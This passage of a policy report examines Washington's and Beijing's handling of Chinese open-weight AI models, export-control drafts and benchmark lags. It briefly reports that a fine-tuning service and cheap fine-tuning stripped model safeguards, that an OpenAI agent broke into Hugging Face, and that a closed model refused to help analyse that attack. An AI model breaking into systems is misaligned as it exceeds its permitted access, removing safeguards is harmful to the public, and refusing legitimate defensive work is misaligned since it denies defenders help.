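The Entity List is an odd tool for this purpose, because it restricts what others may supply to a listed company. A source told Axios that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them. But Zhipu is already on the list, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that two major coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" to apply export controls to what American companies obtain from abroad.

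The industry mostly opposed restrictions. A letter from 179 AI companies, which OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined, urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open models. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, but OpenAI's signature weakens that accusation. Nvidia sells the chips that many American companies would use to run the Chinese models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said those companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use the models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

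Several proposals fall between a ban and doing nothing. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes that Washington sanction laboratories that extract American models' capabilities by fraud, but leave open models and ordinary distillation alone. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government first test Chinese models, then publish the results and turn them into standards. The Commerce Department could then use its supply-chain powers against particular developers or uses. It has already used such powers against a single company, prohibiting the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in June 2024, and against a whole category of technology, restricting Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars in January 2025.

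*Regulate, Don't Ban* would apply the same tests to all models, American and Chinese, and make access to the US market depend on passing. China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens AI models before their public release. Equal treatment would also be easier to defend to allies. However, the proposed tests cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and would probably miss a flaw that appears only on politically sensitive subjects. Losing market access is a weak threat to a developer that gives its model away, so in practice the rule would have to bind the American companies that host the model.

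### What Washington has done instead

By early December 2026 the United States had not imposed a general ban. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing models before release explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released. The government has concentrated on its own computers. Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

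Bills in Congress would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies from buying or using the models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models from a list of Chinese developers that includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Huawei, along with models substantially derived from theirs. Zhou expects a chilling effect beyond government, because a software company with one federal customer may find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product.

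The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring private companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne describes this as an attempt to discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that such a label would mean little unless the public could also see test results for the model.

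Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). So far, private investment has done more than Congress to support American open models. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and is far smaller than Kimi K3.

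### The open-weight paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest case against restriction, starting with the countries that cannot train a leading model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. For much of the rest of the world, downloading a model, often a smaller version that runs on ordinary servers, is one of the few ways to keep AI under local control. If governments restricted open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects some users to obtain them informally, some to rely more on foreign clouds and others to turn to providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI.

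Gomes also disputes that closed models are safe from tampering. In 2024, Qi and colleagues undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. This is a fair point, but OpenAI can at least inspect what its customers submit and close their accounts.

Gomes therefore concludes that controls belong in the hardware that trains and runs models. Chips would produce a verifiable record of the work they had done, a process called attestation, and the system would limit computing power for work without such a record. Weights could then circulate freely while inspectors monitored large-scale uses. Gomes does not expect hardware controls to be enough, and would add safety evaluations, legal liability and an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

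The evidence supports Gomes's account of the problem better than the proposed solution. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This is reasonable evidence that staff get around company bans, although such tools include closed services as well as open models. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but that network evaded a control on hardware, and Gomes wants to put the new controls on hardware too. Many small models run on consumer computers with no attestation. For larger models, the estimates that Ansari collected imply that chips with suitable meters won't be common for several years, and Huawei would also have to build such chips.

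The displacement argument also applies much better to some users than to others. A ministry in a country without data centres may well look for another source, and American law would have trouble reaching it anyway. A company like Airbnb, which has lawyers, would probably comply with the law.

### Files that nobody can recall

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours restrictions, acknowledges that a ban cannot recall models people have already downloaded. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that an American ban would leave everyone else free to use the models, including for cyberattacks, and would put American researchers at a disadvantage. A ban would also deprive defenders of models they can use to investigate attacks. When an OpenAI agent broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed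 American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and it refused. The company then used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

A ban can still change behaviour even though released weights cannot be recalled. Large companies generally obey the law, so a ban would reduce American businesses' reliance on Chinese models and their exposure to hidden flaws. It would do very little to stop a criminal who already has the weights. The inability to recall weights therefore matters more if the main worry is misuse than if it is dependence.

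Derivatives complicate any rule, including the milder ones. Section 1651 defines them to include models that developers make by fine-tuning, distillation, merging several models or quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory). The word "substantially" in the definition is hard to apply. Thomson Reuters says that it has "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses, and it is unclear how much retraining would make the model no longer Chinese for legal purposes. An inspector who has both sets of weights can often tell that one came from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But a company that sells access to a model, as Anysphere does with Composer 2, does not have to show anyone the weights, and distillation does not copy any. An AI bill of materials would rely on every company in the chain to declare honestly what it had used.

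### When Washington restricts American models

The US government has at times restricted American models more than it has yet restricted Chinese ones. Under the diffusion rule, for example, an American laboratory would have needed permission to send its largest closed models to many countries, while a Chinese laboratory could publish a comparable model to the whole world. One practical reason for exempting open weights was that a licence cannot stop a file that is already abroad. The Trump administration never enforced the controls on closed weights and has now rescinded them.

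The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

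That is a good reason to keep an open model in reserve. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications, especially open models that users can run with little risk (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). But he also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks was more worried, and warned that restricting access to the best American models undercut Trump's own strategy.

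There is little direct evidence that the order moved users to Chinese models. The three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese, but by then Kimi K3 had also come out, at a much lower price than comparable American models. Airbnb and Anysphere had drawn the House committees' attention by April, two months before the order, so they must have had other reasons for using Chinese models. The effect is most likely among buyers who care more about uninterrupted service than about having the best model, such as a government department or a hospital. These buyers can store a copy of an open model and run it only if their American supplier cuts them off. Usage figures would not show these stored copies.

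Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one of several protections, along with negotiated guarantees of access and enough domestic computing power to run models. They warn that this protection is more vulnerable to political decisions than people assume, because the United States could restrict the use of Chinese models and China could stop its laboratories from publishing the best ones.

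A foreign government could avoid much of that exposure by downloading an American open model, such as Beam or Nvidia's Nemotron. The Commerce Department could not switch off the copy, and the user would not depend on a Chinese developer for the next version. This makes the committees' first recommendation, to build an American alternative, attractive even to opponents of a ban. But an American alternative would do nothing about misuse. The committees cite an estimate that it cost about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, and anyone could try the same with a downloaded American model.

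## China's argument for open models and domestic chips

Chinese officials defend open models as national policy, but companies build most of China's leading ones and have their own reasons for giving them away. Opponents in Washington still tend to treat these models as an instrument of Beijing. Foreign users depend on both the government and the companies, since either could stop the supply of new models.

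### The official case

Xi Jinping gave the most prominent statement of the policy on 17 July 2026, when he urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this wording to China's 2017 AI development plan. It then meant sharing software and research in general, and now covers open weights too.

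Officials present this openness as a benefit to everyone, especially countries that cannot afford to train a leading model. China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) says it wants to help the Global South build its own AI capacity. It also promises easier technology exports to fellow members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, so some of the help depends on joining.

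At home, China aims to spread AI through its economy quickly. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) connects this aim to slowing growth and an ageing population. A manufacturer can adapt an open model to its own production line without paying a licence fee. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets for adoption in science, industry and public services. A later plan for manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for the deep use of three to five general models in factories and for specialised models covering every sector. The government also subsidises the use of AI, partly because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software.

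Open models have also improved China's standing abroad. In Webster's view, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than most people had thought, probably including many Chinese officials. People who build on Chinese models may come to think better of China and buy cloud services from the companies that made the models.

The insurance argument applies to both models and chips, because a country that relies on foreign technology can lose access to it at short notice. The US government has provided many examples, from the chip controls of 2022 to the order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June 2026. Open weights protect against part of this risk, because nobody can switch off a copy that a Chinese company already holds. Domestic chips are meant to protect against the rest. Luong describes how Gansu, Guizhou and Inner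 Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and subsidised data centres in China often run on Chinese chips. Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 makes sense as part of the same policy. However, the policy leaves developers short of chips, because Huawei cannot yet make enough to replace the ones they are doing without.

Open models also make domestic chips easier to adopt. Engineers at Huawei or Cambricon can download Qwen and tune their software for it without asking Alibaba, whereas they would need the developer's cooperation to do this for a closed model. But anyone can do the same for Nvidia's chips, so publishing a model does not in itself create demand for Chinese hardware. Creating that demand takes subsidies, import restrictions or a developer that chooses to support Chinese chips first.

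### Openness paired with control

Xi's speech set out four "views" on the international development of AI. The first was openness and common benefit, and the second was a demand to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure security and controllability". He closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control.

Webster thinks some observers read too much into the line on open source when they took it to mean that China would keep publishing models whatever the risks. The Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security, and its main regulation on generative AI gives them equal weight. On this reading, the government has embraced open models but has not decided how much risk from them it will accept.

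Webster also considers what might change officials' minds. Webster doubts the common suggestion that open models will help dissidents organise, since getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible trigger. A joint US and British government assessment rated the offensive hacking abilities of recent Chinese models significantly behind, which may explain why officials have allowed their release so far. The gap is shrinking, though. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) describes Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

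Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. This is probably right, but their inaction may also reflect an unresolved debate among officials. Ten days before Xi spoke, Reuters reported that officials were discussing restrictions on advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones.

### Why companies give models away

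A start-up that publishes a good model quickly becomes known, which helps it raise money and recruit. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021 by former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime, built its name partly on widely downloaded models. Its share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The chip shortage gives companies another reason to release open models. Webster points out that a developer with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can serve those users on their own chips. The developer loses some revenue but still gets attention for the model, and it can save its chips for research.

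Low prices then help win paying customers. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens through a paid service, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the index that Luong used, cost $4.81. Open weights also attract customers, because they can start with the developer's service and later move the model to their own servers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, ranks openness near the top of the factors developers consider when choosing a model. Alibaba can also earn money from Qwen users who pay for its cloud services.

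These reasons are strongest for a company that is trying to catch up. A company that already has a famous model and millions of users gains less from each free release and gives away more. Moonshot's licences have become stricter. The licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. A year later, the licence for Kimi K3 required larger sellers of model access to negotiate with Moonshot first. That clause is aimed at companies that would otherwise collect the revenue from Moonshot's work, and it does not affect a hospital or manufacturer running K3 for its own staff. DeepSeek, however, published V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use and resell the model.

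It is hard to say how much of China's openness comes from the state. The 2017 plan encouraged open-source AI, and governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested in it. Luong finds that the number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. State support could explain this growth, but it could be explained equally well by companies copying a strategy that had worked for Meta and then for DeepSeek. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips, which also matters for understanding the effects of US controls. Because companies have strong commercial reasons to publish their models, they may need the government's permission more than its encouragement.

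### The two loops

Luong describes two feedback loops through which openness might benefit China as a whole. In the digital loop, people adopt open models, adapt them and publish the results. Other developers build on those results, the models improve, and more people adopt them. In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use the models, and their operations produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Those data make the next models better suited to industry.

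The early steps of the digital loop are well documented. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Chinese companies also build on each other's work. ByteDance fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to make a video-captioning model, which became the most downloaded model on the site late that year. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen and said the result could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

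It is much less certain that all this activity improves the next generation of leading models. A company that sells access to a closed model can learn from what its customers ask, but Alibaba learns nothing from a private copy of Qwen unless the user publishes something or reports a fault. Most derivatives are small adaptations for particular tasks, so their number is a poor guide to how many contain an idea that Alibaba would want to use. The techniques that laboratories publish alongside their models may matter more. DeepSeek, for example, popularised large mixture-of-experts designs among leading open models.

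Luong supports the physical loop mainly with examples and with what "could" follow. One factory in Guangdong inspects its products with AI and high-definition cameras, which has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. This is good evidence that AI can help a factory, but not that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to keep their production data from competitors.

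Luong acknowledges that Chinese developers have trouble getting data. The data security law limits the sharing of personal data between companies, and censors keep deleting Chinese web pages. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck. The government had already begun to respond, issuing accounting standards in 2023 that let companies record data as assets and setting up a national platform for registering public data in March 2025. The accounting change may encourage a market in industrial data, but companies that count their data as an asset may also guard them more closely.

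Luong concludes that US chip controls mainly affect the digital loop and may be aimed at the wrong part of the competition, because small industrial models need little computing power. This underrates how much small models depend on large ones. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model was good at reasoning because it was trained on examples generated by R1, a far larger model. If chip controls hold back the largest Chinese models, they will eventually hold back the small ones derived from them too. Running AI in every factory also takes a lot of chips, even if no single factory needs many. Luong argues more convincingly that a country could gain a great deal from models well short of the frontier.

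### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the commerce ministry had consulted major AI and chip companies in July about keeping important technology in the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the companies that discussed limits on foreign access, including to unreleased models.

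Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need a licence for export if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The first figure is the one the Biden administration used for closed weights in its diffusion rule. It would have caught few Chinese models until recently. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as China's largest training run of 2025, and it used about a seventh as much compute. The other two conditions are stricter in practice. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it in the top ten.

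A separate rule in the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on the less sensitive category of "important data". The prohibition would also cover certain agents for defence, critical infrastructure and government. It is much narrower than a ban on exporting China's best models, although Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) makes it sound like one by quoting an analyst who says that "core large models" fall under it.

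Most of the ways in which Chinese models reach foreign users would remain open. This is how the commerce ministry explained the treatment of restricted models:

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer has already published the weights | No licence |
| The developer publishes the weights in future | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
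| The developer installs the model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Users reach it through an API, a website or an app | No licence |
| Users run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |

The ministry says it will grant automatic licences almost as soon as a company applies. The licences would also cover Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, so Beijing would gain a record of where those centres are without blocking them. A Chinese company expanding in Malaysia could therefore need permission from Washington for its chips, under the US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres, and from Beijing for the technology that connects them.

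Automatic licences would also be available for technology that Chinese designers send abroad to have chips made. Although the government wants self-sufficiency, this is a small concession that some Chinese designers still need foreign foundries.

Announcement No. 48 of the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) put one part of the plan into effect at once. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Public comments closed on 15 November.

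### Whether openness is ending

Those who think openness is ending point to the direction of policy. In July officials were discussing limits that might include open weights, and by October they had drafted thresholds that cover the best models from every leading Chinese laboratory. Moonshot has tightened its licence in the meantime. A company planning to build on Chinese models for the next five years has reason to worry about these changes.

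The details of the draft suggest otherwise. It exempts weights that are already public, and Caixin (财新网), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), highlights the automatic licences for future releases. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were available for download within a week of the announcement. The licence for Kimi K3 is poor evidence of a political shift, because Moonshot has an ordinary commercial reason to charge companies that resell its model.

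The history behind the draft also suggests that officials were worried more about foreign buyers acquiring Chinese AI companies than about free downloads. Rong traces the draft largely to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The new registration rules cover the same steps, such as a sale of intellectual property or a change of owner. Publishing weights gives foreigners a copy of a finished model, but Meta would have acquired the team, the unpublished code and the right to stop anyone else from using them.

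The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear that it could close it, and the evidence favours that reading. The draft would still require laboratories to apply for a licence before publishing a model above the thresholds, which would give officials advance notice of the release. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away, they could move such releases from automatic to ordinary licences without creating a new system.

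Cyber capabilities are the most likely reason for such a change. The draft would already prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. That supports Webster's guess from two months earlier. A general model can have the same capabilities without anyone labelling it a hacking tool, and officials would have to decide whether a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities should still get an automatic licence.

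A refusal would not affect copies that people abroad already have, but it would deny them the next version. Beijing, unlike Washington, can step in before a Chinese laboratory publishes anything. If American officials want a dangerous Chinese model kept off the internet, they will probably have to persuade their Chinese counterparts. They could try to do so through the dialogue on advanced AI that the two governments set up in September 2026.

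## How capable and how widely used Chinese open-weight models are

If Beijing withheld the next Chinese model, the loss to foreign users would depend on how much better it was than the alternatives and how many people wanted it. Politicians and journalists often conflate three claims about Chinese models: that they lead among open-weight models, that the best of them come close to the best closed models, and that people around the world use them. The evidence for the lead is strong. How close they come to closed models depends on the test, and most of the recorded use is of small models that are far less capable than frontier models.

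### How the lead moved from Llama to Chinese models

Around the end of 2023, the French company Mistral supplied most of the open language models that people downloaded. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes how Meta took over in 2024 with Llama 3, which came in a range of sizes under a permissive licence. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September and won over many of the developers who had been fine-tuning Llama. A year later, Qwen passed Llama in total downloads.

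By quality, China moved ahead in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chinese models have led the open field since then, but the leading company keeps changing:

- November 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judges the most capable Chinese model so far.
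- April 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tie for first place among open models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro just behind, in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).
- June 2026: Zhipu releases GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- July 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
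- November 2026: Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still led the open models on 3 December, as Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found.

China's lead is therefore more secure than any one company's. If Moonshot stopped publishing open-weight models, Zhipu or DeepSeek would probably release a comparable one within months.

### What American developers offer now

Meta no longer competes for this lead. It has stopped updating Llama, and Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, as a closed model. OpenAI came closest to taking Meta's place when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open models, in August 2025. The larger one, with about 120 billion parameters, scored slightly below the best Chinese open model in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, but Chinese developers soon widened their lead. On Epoch AI's capability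 index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 141 and Kimi K2.6 scores 152, a bigger gap than the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

American developers released few large open models of their own in the first seven months of 2026. A summer report from Hugging Face compared the largest new model from each country month by month. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, with 952 billion, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) covered the report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), accusing American developers in the headline of copying China's homework. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were versions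 of Chinese models. But AMD and Nvidia publish large numbers of models to show off their chips, and many of the American versions were compressed copies or conversions for particular hardware, which is different from copying research.

The strongest American open model is now Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026, eleven days after the House committees found no American match for the Chinese open models. On the index Raschka used, Ergo scores 323 and the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. Ergo is closer to Kimi than Kimi is to Claude. Raschka puts Ergo and Kimi about three months apart.

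American open models can also attract users without being the best. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is smaller than Ultra, had 17 to 20 times their target downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. Evidently, many users want an American model if there is a good one of the right size.

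### The gap to the best closed models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 persuaded many people that China had caught up with the US in AI. It can take in a million tokens at once, and it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks the company published and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

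Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model.

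By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models in 2024, before China took the lead in open-weight models. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Chinese models' lags have shrunk since DeepSeek-R1, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a week closer to the best closed models at release than Llama 3.1 had been.

Epoch AI reached a similar result using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. This method favors open models because it treats a close result as a tie. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated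 score.

The gap also widens or narrows with each release. Epoch AI's average gap for early 2026 was eight points. By 1 September, after Kimi K3, it was down to five, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap at two to five months on another composite ranking, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

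CAISI's estimates are longer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model solves a task is

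p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts capability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

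CAISI reduced the risk of bias in its evaluation by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results, and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps matter because a US government agency might seem to have a motive for finding Chinese models weak. A stronger objection is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was not clearly the best Chinese model that month. Artificial Analysis scored it at 52, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54, and GPT-5.5 at 60.

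### Why one model can have five different lags

Evaluators have also disagreed about a single model, GLM-5.2, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole disagreement. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said that its coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The next day, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured GLM-5.2's lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI then ran general and cyber tests, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) added cyber results.

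| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks, reported by Zhipu | Between Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tests, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| All fields, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Long cyber exercises, UK AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 7 months |

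Part of the difference comes from whether developers can see the questions in advance. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers try to raise their scores on widely reported tests. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively, and says its estimate may understate the gap as a result.

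Some public tests also show large gaps, so secrecy is not the only reason. On the most difficult set in CTF-Archive, a public collection of hard hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. By contrast, every model in CAISI's comparison scored above 97% on one school mathematics contest, so that test could not show a large gap. An average that includes many easy tests will make almost any two good models look alike.

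Coding results vary because coding includes very different tasks. Kimi K3 came first when people judged web pages, and GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a similar contest to design a page in a single attempt. Porting a whole program, by contrast, takes many steps, and one early mistake can spoil all the later work. UK AISI found the same pattern in cyber security, where GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks and by seven months on long exercises.

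Closed developers can also jump ahead in one field. UK AISI recorded some of its largest ever gains in cyber ability in April 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and by October the best open model was six to seven months behind in that field, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also lists a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

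A model's score can also depend on how much it may write before it answers. CAISI limited the number of tokens each model could use on its agent tasks. According to *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. A model that needs many tokens to reach the right answer will do better under Moonshot's conditions than under CAISI's.

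Estimates of a lag of nine months or more usually compare older models or count closed models that have not been released. Before Kimi K3, American executives and officials were reassured by estimates of six to 12 months, and UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for earlier open models. Most published estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. If an American laboratory had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro six months before it released one, Raschka's estimate of three months would become nine. That longer lag matters to a government worried about the balance of power, but not to a company choosing between products.

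The best estimate is that the Chinese open-weight models on the market in December 2026 trail the frontier by about three months on broad public tests and perhaps six on long or unfamiliar work. The six-month figure is less certain because CAISI's broad assessment of GLM-5.2 dates from July, before Kimi K3 was released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later that month, covered only cyber skills. Thezvi guessed that K3 was at least four months behind overall and more likely six.

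Even an exact lag in months would not show how much better the leading closed model is. When GLM-5.2 matched a GPT-5.4 score from 3.4 months earlier, it had 51 points on Artificial Analysis's index, but Fable 5 already had 60. If closed models improve faster, the capability gap can keep growing even while open models stay three months behind.

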